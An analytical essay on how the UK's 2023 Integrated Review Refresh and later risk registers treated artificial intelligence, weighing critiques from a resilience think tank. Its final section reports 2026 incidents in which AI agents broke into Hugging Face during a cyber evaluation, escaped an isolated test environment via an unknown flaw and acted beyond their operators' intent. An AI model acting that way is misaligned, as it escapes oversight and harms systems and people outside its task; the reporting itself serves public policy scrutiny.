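# Artificial intelligence in the UK's Integrated Review Refresh 2023

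## What the Refresh was and what it says about AI

The *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* is a UK government policy paper on security, defence, development and foreign policy. Rishi Sunak's government published it on 13 March 2023 to update the strategy that Boris Johnson's government had issued in March 2021. The Refresh runs to about sixty pages, most of them about Russia, China, alliances and military spending. Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in ten passages. Most describe it as a field in which Britain is strong or should be stronger, and one links it to harm.

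### The 2021 Review and its update

An integrated review is a statement of national strategy that covers the armed forces, intelligence, diplomacy, overseas aid, trade, and parts of economic and science policy, which governments often plan separately. British governments have held a strategic review every five years since 2010, according to the military historian Hew Strachan (2021), in *Global Britain in a competitive age*. When Johnson announced the next one in February 2020, he promised it would go beyond a traditional review. COVID-19 delayed the UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), or the 2021 Review, until 16 March 2021. Ministers meant it to guide officials, including those in departments never previously considered part of national security, and to serve as a basis for later spending decisions.

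In the original Integrated Review of March 2021, Boris Johnson's vision for 2030 had Britain holding "a leading edge in critical areas such as artificial intelligence", and the first of the review's four objectives was to sustain strategic advantage through science and technology. Six months later, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". The ambition to lead in AI was therefore settled policy more than a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

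The 2021 Review had set goals to 2025. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted that timetable, and Liz Truss, briefly Prime Minister that autumn, requested an update (Salerno-Garthwaite, 2023, *In review of the UK's IR Refresh*). Her successor, Sunak, completed it. His government kept the broad direction of 2021 but judged that the world had become more dangerous faster than it had expected. The first reason it gave was the invasion, which had brought large-scale land war back to Europe and whose outcome ministers now saw as closely tied to British security. The second was what it called systemic competition, the contest between states over the nature of the international order. The main concern here was China, whose ruling party ministers accused of seeking an order more favourable to its own authoritarian system while drawing closer to Russia. The government also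 cited rivalry over technology, trade and energy, worsening climate and migration pressures, and the effect of all this on household bills.

Both documents drew wide attention. RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh*, a collection of commentary from a London defence think tank, recalls that the government had billed the 2021 review as the most radical assessment of Britain's place in the world since the Cold War. In *The Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Schnorrenberg (2023) called the update a key geostrategic document and noted that Germany was still working on its own national security strategy.

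The government arranged its plans under four "pillars". The first is shaping the international environment, which means working with other countries for an open and stable order. The second, deterrence and defence, covers the armed forces, NATO, hostile acts short of war, and ways to keep rivalry between major powers from escalating into conflict. The third, resilience, covers repairing the weaknesses in energy, the economy, democratic life, cyber security and the border that expose the country to crises and hostile states. The fourth is strategic advantage, which the government defined as the UK's "relative ability to achieve our objectives compared to our competitors".

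Under that definition, a country gains strategic advantage by doing better than its rivals, so a danger from AI that affected every country equally would barely count. Four of the ten passages on AI are in this pillar, and none are in the pillars on defence and resilience.

### ChatGPT, Bard and foundation models

The Refresh mentions two chatbots by name, ChatGPT and Bard. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the Refresh appeared, and Google had only just announced Bard as a rival. Both use foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, as notable examples, and lists generating text, images and audio among the uses. The Refresh defines foundation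 models less fully. It describes them as "a rapidly-advancing type of AI" and mentions large language models, which produce text, as one variety.

Ditchley's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), the briefing for a conference on 23 and 24 February, opened by saying that AI was moving faster than many had expected. It also described a disagreement between those who held that the new models could only imitate what people had written and those who saw a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Less than three weeks after the conference, the government published the Refresh, which discussed the speed of the technology but did not address the argument about general intelligence.

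### The passages on AI, in order

AI first appears in Sunak's foreword, under the last of four priorities, investment in national strengths. Sunak called Britain "a top five nation in innovation, artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber" and said that investing in these areas would make the country more resilient in the long term. The accompanying commitment of £20 billion a year for research and development by 2024/25 covers all fields, with no separate share for AI. The printed edition (Command Paper 811) also has a page of graphics on national strengths, including one that shows the UK in third place in an index of AI readiness.

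The overview then briefly mentions AI twice. It first lists the National AI Strategy among supporting strategies. Its summary of the 2021 Review then names AI, along with quantum computing, engineering biology, nuclear technology, cyber and space, as a field that is vital to prosperity and in which states increasingly compete.

In its account of what had changed since 2021, the Refresh says that technology had advanced and become more widely available "in some areas – such as AI". It says these advances were driving social and economic change but also making it easier to "threaten, harm and damage" countries, societies and individuals from a distance, in some cases anonymously. As evidence, it cites the spread of commercial spyware, ransomware and offensive cyber capabilities among states and other groups.

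The government's concern here was misuse. As powerful tools become easier to get, a hostile state or a criminal gang can do damage from far away, and the victim may never learn who was responsible. The passage mentions AI only as an example, between dashes, and its illustrations are hacking tools of a kind that existed long before ChatGPT. The response is similarly general. The government stressed the importance of engaging with technology companies and shaping norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace and emerging technology, but attached no new body, law or budget to the point. The next paragraph is about the race between states for technological advantage, with American and European subsidies for computer chips as its examples.

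AI appears again in the fourteenth of the fifteen headline conclusions. A new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would coordinate work towards "a durable competitive edge" in science and technology, with five priority areas: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. In the same conclusion, the UK Government promised a joint task force with industry "to build the UK's capability in foundation models". It wrote that these models would have "far-reaching implications for the UK's security and prosperity". This is the Refresh's strongest statement on the importance of AI, but it doesn't specify whether the implications for security are good or bad. Other conclusions include funding figures, with £5 billion for defence over two years, up to £50 million for sanctions and economic deterrence, and £20 million for the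 BBC World Service, but the government gave no budget, chair or starting date for the task force.

The first pillar covers the rules of the digital world. The government complained that authoritarian states were trying to rewrite them, both by supplying infrastructure and by pressing for state control in international bodies. Britain would respond by promoting open and democratic norms, along with "effective accountability and oversight". The Refresh lists AI here alongside digital standards and internet and data governance. Britain would work through channels it already used, including the G7, the UK AI Standards Hub, and the Global Partnership for AI, an international forum that works with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Ministers also said they would "engage creatively" where existing institutions left gaps. Safety could fit under oversight and standards, but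 the government's stated concern was which states would write the rules.

The Refresh discusses AI most fully under its fourth pillar. At the start of that pillar's discussion of science and technology, the government promised to get better at understanding the intentions and capabilities of allies and adversaries, and to respond to social and economic disruption and "new national security risks" arising from global trends in science and technology. That sentence does not name AI. A reader may fairly include it, since AI heads the list of priority technologies two paragraphs later, but the text does not identify the risks or assign anyone to study them.

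The government made the same four commitments for each of the five priority technologies: a clear route to assured access, a strong voice in how the world develops and uses the technology, a managed approach to supply-chain risks, and a plan to protect Britain's advantage as it grows. These are based on a model from the 2021 Review called "own, collaborate, access", under which the country decides whether to lead in a technology, develop it with partners or obtain it from others. The only risk specified in this passage is a break in supply.

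In the next paragraph, on foundation models, the government wrote that ChatGPT and Bard had shown the "powerful potential" of technologies built on them, and that the Taskforce would ensure Britain was "at the forefront". The Taskforce would bring experts together and report to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. Its two standing functions were to advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models, meaning capacity under the country's own control, and to advise ministers directly. One of its first jobs would be to present a mission "focused on advancing the UK's AI capability" and to rank the options for action and investment that would benefit society and the economy. The March wording includes no duty to test models for dangerous abilities or to study how they might fail. Direct advice to ministers could have covered these matters, and the body later turned to the risks of the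 most advanced models under a new name, as techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* records.

The Refresh said Britain would seek a leading role in access to data in order to compete in AI, quantum technologies and robotics. It would encourage investment in data-sharing infrastructure, work to remove barriers to using data across borders, and press for more public data sets, while giving individuals more control over their personal information. Ministers promised that legislation on new technologies in general would balance people's security and privacy with businesses' freedom to innovate. The three bills they cited were on digital markets, data protection and online safety, not AI.

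The Refresh last mentions AI when describing the government's own use of it. A new hub for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly or commercially available information, would invest in people and in technical capabilities "including AI and data science", so that decisions would be based on the most accurate and wide-ranging data available. The hub would build partly on the National Situation Centre, whose data analysis had supported the response to the invasion of Ukraine, extreme heat and strikes. The Refresh does not discuss what might go wrong if an AI system misinterpreted its sources.

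### Proportions, wording and omissions

Six of the ten passages concern national advantage: the foreword, the summary of the 2021 Review, the headline conclusion, and the paragraphs on priority technologies, foundation models and data. The passage on intelligence analysis is arguably a seventh, since it treats AI as a useful tool and falls under the same pillar. Of the other three, one concerns international rules, one is only the title of a strategy, and one concerns danger. By any reasonable count, passages on advantage far outnumber those on danger. Counting the unnamed "new national security risks" would add a second passage on danger, and counting the graphic in the printed edition would add another on advantage.

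AI is also missing from the places where the government discussed threats at length. Under defence and resilience, the Refresh covers disinformation, ransomware, biological hazards and the chance that nuclear powers might misjudge one another, but links none of these to AI. In a passage on arms control, the government wanted companies and technologists to help in understanding "the risks and opportunities of dual-use and other new technologies", without naming AI. The explanation of its new method of assessing national risks does not mention AI either. These omissions are better evidence of what the government chose to publish than of what officials believed, because the drafters drew on classified intelligence assessments and warned that the pillars did not cover policy exhaustively.

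The word "transformative" does not appear in the web or print version of the Refresh. A month later, the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described the "transformational impact of this type of AI" on public services. The Refresh uses "existential" to describe the threats of climate change and biodiversity loss, not AI, and uses "accidental" in reference to the release of biological agents.

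The Refresh does not discuss accidents with AI systems, the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe, or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It also announces no AI summit, although it lists several other diplomatic events: a NATO summit in Vilnius, a June 2023 conference on Ukraine's recovery, and two events that Britain would host in 2024, an African investment summit and a meeting of the European Political Community.

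## Whether the Refresh should have named AI as a danger

The Refresh's emphasis on advantage rested on a security argument, though the government never set it out in one place. A country that cannot build or run advanced AI must get it from others, on their terms. Its diplomats have less influence when states negotiate rules for AI, and its intelligence agencies find it harder to judge what a rival's systems can do. If that is right, building AI capability helps protect the country.

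Most of the steps in the argument appear in the two reviews. In 2021 the UK Government said one reason to build capability in a technology was that "future dependence on non-allied sources of supply carries unacceptable risks". It also expected technology to develop faster than international rules, and states to compete over the new ones. In the 2023 Refresh, it called strategic advantage "indispensable" to the country's freedom of action and freedom from coercion, and said its work on scientific and technological advantage underpinned its diplomacy on international rules for AI. Ukraine was an example, because technology and information warfare had helped it hold back a larger aggressor.

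The approach was deliberate. Ministers credited the 2021 Review with "moving away from a predominantly risk-management approach to national security" and towards engaging early in areas that would matter to both prosperity and security. This choice gave the government a reason to present AI first as something Britain should be good at.

However, owning a powerful model does not by itself protect a country from a criminal who uses someone else's. Capability protects people only if the country uses some of it to find out what models can do and to prepare defences, and the Refresh did not give the Taskforce that duty.

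### The objection from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, published its *Response to the ‘Integrated Review Refresh 2023’* (2023) within days of the Refresh. It welcomed much of the Refresh, including the emphasis on resilience, the longer timescales for assessing risk and the use of outside challenge. AI was one short item in its list of concerns. The centre objected that the government had "consistently referenced" AI as an innovation opportunity, and wanted ministers to recognise it as a risk too, particularly in disinformation, cyber security and critical infrastructure. It added that regulating against the risk would help to make innovation reliable and safe rather than inhibit it.

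The case for naming a danger in a national strategy is largely administrative. Officials take their priorities from such documents, and a danger that ministers have not named is unlikely to get a budget, a deadline or anyone responsible for it. The centre made a similar complaint about the government's plan to identify national vulnerabilities, saying the government had largely failed to explain the process, the resulting actions and the funding. It wanted each gap to have a named owner and a fixed timescale.

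"Consistently" is too strong, because the Refresh does have one passage on harm. But ministers attached no specific measure to that passage, so the centre's underlying complaint is still valid.

Ministers could have answered that they had dealt with all three of the centre's areas by other means. On disinformation, they had a new directorate in the Foreign Office, a Defending Democracy Taskforce and the Online Safety Bill. On cyber security, they planned to harden critical government functions significantly by 2025, and cited the August 2022 ransomware attack on the NHS 111 service as a reason for urgency. On infrastructure, they promised stronger security regulations and a new National Protective Security Authority to advise businesses. The Refresh also calls for more "threat-agnostic" capabilities against terrorism, crime and hostile states, meaning ones that work whatever the source of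 the threat. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

This defence of the Refresh is reasonable up to a point, but planners who never ask whether AI will make attacks cheaper or more frequent cannot tell whether their defences are large enough. When the Refresh discusses emerging technology under resilience, it focuses mainly on keeping that technology out of hostile hands through advice to companies and tighter export controls. These measures protect British technology from theft but do little for people whom the technology might harm.

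### The missing words on catastrophic events

The centre also noticed, correctly, that the Refresh has no equivalent of the 2021 Review's specific reference to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". In 2021 the UK Government had promised to build resilience against malicious and non-malicious, direct and indirect, acute and chronic risks, including these events.

However, the 2021 sentence covered national risks of every kind and did not mention AI. Ministers weakened a general commitment to prepare for rare disasters when they dropped the phrase, but they did not withdraw a warning about AI. The centre considered whether such disasters might now fall under chronic risks, the lasting problems that the government had begun to assess separately from sudden emergencies. It found this unsatisfactory because an extreme event can also be sudden.

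Ministers did use grave language in other fields. In 2021 they wrote that climate change and biodiversity loss could "threaten the future of humanity" if left unchecked, and in 2023 they reserved the word "existential" for those two problems.

### What the August 2023 briefing asked for

Five months later the think tank returned to the subject with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a joint briefing for policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged the country "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. They thought that with further delay, the risks could turn into widespread harm, or fear of them could put people off using AI and make the country lose its benefits. The second possibility matters for the government's own aim of leading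 in AI, which also requires a public willing to use it.

The briefing follows an AI system from design and training, through first use, to its longer-term spread through society, so that policymakers can deal with each risk near its source. To understand what is happening, the government should get developers to report more about their models to regulators, systematically record incidents, and measure trends such as job displacement. To improve practice, it should promote training methods that protect personal data, coordinate the watermarking of AI-generated content, and work with industry and civil society on impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards.

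The firmest proposals concerned enforcement. Janjeva and colleagues wanted investment in AI assurance, which developers use to show others that their systems are trustworthy. They asked the government to explore using licensing, registration and legal liability to hold developers responsible. They also wanted "red lines" marking where in critical infrastructure nobody should use autonomous agents, which are systems that generate and carry out their own sequence of tasks until they reach a goal. They argued that people had to stay in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

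This went well beyond the think tank's few lines in March. The Refresh's passage on harm is about attackers with better tools, whereas an agent that mismanages a power grid can do damage without an attacker. The briefing also lists loss of control among concerns that experts had identified as early as 1972. Watermarking and the red lines correspond to disinformation and critical infrastructure, two of the areas the think tank had named in March. None of the main recommendations deals specifically with cyber attack, the danger ministers would later write about most urgently.

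### Who should be responsible

Part of the disagreement is about how the government should organise its work on AI. The Refresh left the Taskforce both to build AI capability and to advise ministers on it, under a department whose core function was to place Britain "at the forefront of global scientific and technological advancement". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted separate groups to own, oversee and assure risk, following the "three lines of defence" model used in large companies. In that model, those who run an activity manage its risks, a second group oversees them, and an independent third group checks that the whole arrangement works. The Centre proposed that the government have a chief risk officer and an independent National Resilience Institute that would report to Parliament.

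The centre had made this case to MPs in November 2022 about national risks in general. Applied to AI, the model would prevent the people promoting a technology from being the only ones to assess it. One objection is that few people in government understood foundation models in 2023, and two teams competing for the same experts might both have been weak. That is a good argument for sharing staff and knowledge, but a less persuasive one for letting one team judge its own work.

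The government later partly separated the tasks. In October 2025 an MP asked what progress the science department had made on the national security agenda for AI. The junior minister Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, referred the MP to answers from the previous month. One of these, Narayan's (2025) *National Security*, listed a twentyfold increase in public computing power, a sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million, and research through the AI Security Institute, the testing body that grew out of the Taskforce. Different units thus handled promotion and testing, but both answered to the same department, whereas the centre's model would have required a check from outside it.

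### Risks without numbers

The other point of principle is whether a strategy should name a risk that nobody can yet measure. The National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and officials cannot easily compare a flood or a pandemic with a danger that has no figure for either. Expert disagreement makes this harder, as Janjeva and colleagues observed that most climate scientists agree on which risks matter most, while AI experts did not. This difference may help explain why ministers wrote much more gravely about the climate than about AI, although they never gave it as their reason.

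Yet the government regularly named dangers that it could describe only in words. In the 2021 Review it judged a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by a terrorist group "likely" by 2030, and called another novel pandemic "a realistic possibility". In the Refresh it warned, without giving a probability, that conflict in the Indo-Pacific could have greater global consequences than the war in Ukraine. It could therefore have mentioned AI without putting a number on the risk. Janjeva and colleagues also made their case without trying to quantify or compare risks. They argued that if general-purpose AI kept improving quickly, it might be impossible to predict every danger it could create in every sector, and that this was a reason to govern how developers build and first release certain models.

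The critics have the better case on this point, and ministers later came close to adopting their view. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025 raised the possibility that risks would come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It said, "We do not yet know the full extent of these risks", but added that the country could not ignore them.

### What ministers wrote later

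The *National Security Strategy 2025*, which Keir Starmer's Labour government published on 24 June 2025, kept the argument for capability. One of its three parts concerns "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", and its stated aims include "reducing our dependence on others and their ability to coerce us". The government's online summary does not mention AI. A columnist's account in Forces News, *Pinstripedline assesses the new National Security Strategy report*, describes AI and quantum computing as technologies that could help solve many problems but need careful regulation to avoid creating security risks. techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* lists the upkeep of the AI Security Institute among those commitments.

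By 2026 ministers were more direct. In March Narayan (2026) was asked whether the government would publish an AI security strategy, and replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was preparing for emerging risks, including "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". On 15 April the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models were becoming capable of "finding weaknesses in software, writing the code to exploit them", work that had previously required rare expertise. The AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The institute estimated that the capabilities of the most advanced models were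 doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

The letter gives each position some support. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the right precautions were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats", which is close to the defence that general resilience works whatever the cause. They could also describe the threat in precise terms because the state had its own technical capability, though in testing models for danger rather than building them. The letter doesn't show that ministers should have foreseen Mythos three years earlier, but it does show that cyber attack, one of the three areas the think tank had named, became serious enough for two ministers to write to the country's businesses about it.

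Ministers kept making the older argument as their warnings grew stronger. Thirteen days after the letter, Kendall spoke at RUSI, and the official news release was titled *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (UK government, 2026). In July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote an essay for Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, titled *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026). She listed AI with geopolitical instability, economic coercion and climate change as pressures she expected to get worse. According to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*, Cooper said that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and that governments should agree international guardrails before a catastrophe forced them to.

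## Whether AI belongs in the National Risk Register

The government could also name AI as a danger in the National Risk Register, which affects emergency planning more directly than a strategy does. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the UK. Emergency planners, charities and the companies that run infrastructure use the register to prepare. The 3 August 2023 edition covers 89 risks, from pandemics to plant pests. AI is not one of them, but the government described it in a separate box without a score.

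### How the government scores a risk

According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), officials first consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. A department or other public body then takes ownership of each risk, and officials work with experts on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The current scenario for river flooding, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

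The department next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism, because malicious threats can change more quickly. Officials use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of an accident, while for an attack they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Both methods produce a percentage, so officials can plot the two types of risk on the same chart.

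Officials then score the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine these into one overall impact score, though the register doesn't give the formula. It does give the bands for likelihood and for some of the measures of harm:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
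|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is roughly five times higher than the one before. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. Panels of experts challenge the scores, and officials attach a confidence rating to show how good the evidence is.

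The 2023 edition was the first since the register began in 2008 to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. Officials had finished that assessment in autumn 2022, at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so timing may partly explain why AI is not on the scored list.

### Acute and chronic risks

Whether AI belonged in the register also depended on how risks were defined. The 2022 assessment covered only acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. It left out chronic risks, which are continuing problems that gradually erode the economy, society, way of life or national security, such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics. In the Refresh, the government said it would set up a separate process to identify and assess chronic risks, and the register published five months later kept the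 two types separate.

Ministers said they made the change because the register's users mostly prepare for emergencies. A fire service can train for a flood but has no comparable drill for an ageing population or a slow loss of competitiveness. Governments deal with such chronic problems mainly by changing policy. The UK government accepted that chronic problems and emergencies interact, since climate change makes floods more frequent and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections.

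AI does not fit neatly into either the chronic or the acute category. The government wrote in the register that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but its only two examples were gradual harms: more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly.

### The box on AI

The box is brief. It begins with the opportunities, including progress in pharmaceuticals, which the Taskforce was meant to speed up. It then refers to "a range of potential risks" without naming any, mentions the planned summit on AI safety, and repeats a promise from the government's 2023 AI white paper to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. The neighbouring boxes are more specific. The one on antimicrobial resistance gives an annual toll of 7,600 deaths in the UK, and the one on organised crime gives an annual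 cost of at least £37 billion.

News reports disagreed about whether the government had added AI to the register or dropped it, and the text gives some support to each reading. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI were bringing "opportunities, but also a number of risks", and the box on AI followed a few pages later, so a journalist could fairly report that AI was now in the register. But the box is one of a group that the government introduced as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", straight after explaining that such risks no longer had entries. Read literally, this implies that AI had an entry in the previous edition, published in 2020, and that the government had since removed it.

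AI probably had no score in the 2020 edition of the National Risk Register. The government said that organised crime had featured in that edition, but did not say the same of AI, which it called "another risk being examined". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* compared the two editions and counted 38 risks in the older one. It complained that AI was missing from the acute risks in 2023, but did not say that AI had been removed. Most likely, the 2023 edition added a description of AI without scoring it.

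The box also attributes to the Refresh the idea that many of Britain's areas of strategic advantage, "including AI", bring some vulnerability. None of the ten passages on AI in the Refresh makes that point. The closest is the warning about harm from a distance, but it concerns better tools for attackers rather than weaknesses that come with Britain's own strengths. The government may have taken a general remark about strategic advantage and applied it to AI in August, after publishing the Refresh in March.

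### An illustrative score

A scored entry for AI might describe the failure of an AI system that helps to run a public service, causing 300 deaths and £2 billion in losses. Officials might put the chance of this at 2%. These figures are made up for illustration and don't estimate any real danger.

Three hundred deaths falls in the band from 201 to 1,000, which scores 4 for impact. Losses of £2 billion also score 4. A 2% chance falls in the band from 1% to 5%, which scores 3 for likelihood. If the other dimensions of harm were about as serious, the risk would score 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood overall, the same as the three flooding risks in the 2023 register. If the only harms were deaths and financial losses, the combined impact score could be lower.

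The register gives cyber attacks on infrastructure an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, so the imaginary AI failure would be one step more harmful and one step less likely. However, the cyber entry is an average of several scenarios that the government grouped together because the details were sensitive, and some could score higher than 3 for impact. The register also assesses accidents, such as the AI failure, over five years, but malicious acts, such as cyber attacks, over two. If the risk is constant, the AI failure's 2% is about 0.4% a year, and the cyber attack's 5–25% is roughly 2.5–13% a year. The cyber attack would therefore be at least six times as likely in any given year, although the likelihood scores are only one apart.

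The scale works reasonably well for a disaster of this size, but it gives the same fatality score to every toll above 1,000 deaths. The 2023 pandemic scenario assumed that 2.5% of those who fell ill would die, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. If half the population fell ill, as the 2026 edition assumes, that rate would mean more than 800,000 deaths. Such a pandemic would get the same fatality score as an accident that killed 1,001 people.

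This matters most for very large but very unlikely dangers, which is how some people see the worst outcomes from AI. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 30 for a 2% chance of 1,500 deaths and 1,500 for a 0.1% chance of 1.5 million. Both score 5 for fatalities, but the first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so the second looks like the smaller problem on the chart. Officials might not plot it at all, since a reasonable worst-case scenario excludes highly unlikely variations. However, the chart is meant to help prepare emergency services, not to rank threats to civilisation. It is also only a summary, and planners can read the numbers in the scenario behind each point.

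### Whether AI needs an entry of its own

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience put AI first among ten areas for improvement in the 2023 register. It welcomed the planned central function for AI risks but argued that AI could also have acute effects by worsening accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. It again asked for a named owner for each risk, and wanted the register to cover what would happen if several emergencies struck at once. For chronic risks no longer in the register, it asked for a thorough assessment that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme risks.

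The government's best reply is that the register covers a representative range of emergencies, not every possible cause, and that officials prepare for the consequences many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of a critical service. On this view, the register already covers AI wherever it could contribute to a blackout or a cyber attack, and a separate entry would count the same harm twice.

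But the government does not apply this principle consistently. The 2023 register has separate entries for conventional and cyber attacks on the electricity network, gas, fuel supply and civil nuclear sites. Its stated rule is that a risk gets additional scenarios if they would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". This is a sensible test for AI too. Ransomware written with a chatbot's help probably does not meet it, because the victim would respond in much the same way as to any other ransomware. An AI system that acts on its own and has to be found and stopped while it is causing damage might well meet it.

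The risk from an AI agent that breaks into a computer while pursuing an innocent task would also be hard to score, because the damage may look like an attack even though no human attacker is behind it. Officials assess an attacker's intent for malicious risks, but rely largely on data and modelling for accidents. The category would also determine whether they assessed the risk over two years or five. These difficulties do not rule out an entry, but they help explain why officials might have preferred to begin with a description.

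### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The separate process took more than two years to produce a public result. On 8 July 2025 the government published its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which identifies 26 risks under seven themes. One of the risks, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", comes under technology and cyber security, alongside changes in cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of large technology companies. Disinformation is listed separately under the societal theme.

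The method differs greatly from the one used for floods and attacks. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, officials from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science explained that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that last for years and affect many systems. They used foresight, a set of structured techniques for thinking about possible futures. For each risk, they gathered evidence on the current position and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then explored how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

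The document also has instructions for organisations to try this themselves. Its worked example combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages. Criminals use AI to design ransomware, and companies try to hire more defenders but find too few qualified people. Participants then follow the consequences from one year to twenty or more years ahead, and decide what to change now.

This suits the slow effects of AI better than a score would. Nobody can give a useful five-year probability for "AI changes the labour market", and the analysis covers about as long a period as the think tank had asked for. But an AI risk without a score cannot compete directly with a flood for attention or money. The analysis also does not commit anyone to act, since officials cautioned that the mitigations it lists were examples and "may not represent current government policy". Ministers planned to publish the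 next analysis before the end of the Parliament, which is slow for this technology.

### Loss of control and the science department's register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis, the security minister, replied on 25 February but did not answer yes or no. He wrote that the 2025 edition of the register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it too. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss-of-control scenarios.

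By then, officials took loss of control seriously enough to write scenarios about it. But a register kept inside the science department is less useful to a local emergency planner or a water company than a public one. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios, say how likely the department thought they were, or explain how anyone outside it should prepare.

### The 2026 edition

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios. The official guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but it describes two ways AI affects the scored list. Departments that own a risk must now show, at every update, how chronic risks including AI "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The government also monitors how AI changes existing risks such as cyber attacks, which AI can automate,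 speed up and open to less skilled people.

This edition added seven new risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), ministers linked the new entries on cyber attacks against data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government rated each of the three as 5–25% likely and moderate in impact, the same scores that cyber attacks on infrastructure received in 2023. Another new risk is interference in democracy, which could take the form of a deterioration of online information. This partly supports the think tank's claim that disinformation can have acute effects.

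The addition closest to an AI accident is "digital resilience failure", which the government based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. These ranges are wide enough to include the imaginary AI failure described earlier. The government published this entry despite being very unsure about it, which weakens the argument that AI is too uncertain to score. But none of the additions the government announced covers an AI system acting outside its operators' control.

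The new requirement on departments improves on the 2023 box because it makes the owner of each risk consider AI, instead of leaving the subject to one page of general text. It works best where AI makes a familiar emergency worse, and less well where the emergency begins with AI, because no department owns that as an acute risk. The same month, the Cabinet Office again placed AI under longer-term challenges in a progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), with risks to the economy, jobs and social trust.

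### Incidents caused by AI agents

Also in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a discrete incident caused by AI, which the evaluator METR described in August. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute among those that had reported cases over the summer of agents acting beyond what their operators intended. In one case an agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and in another hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days.

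Narayan also said that all the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practices together with thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. Nothing in the statement suggests harm on the scale of the register's entries. That is a fair reason not to give AI agents a high score, but it does little to justify leaving them out of the register, which is meant for emergencies that have not yet happened, such as a conventional attack on the UK mainland.

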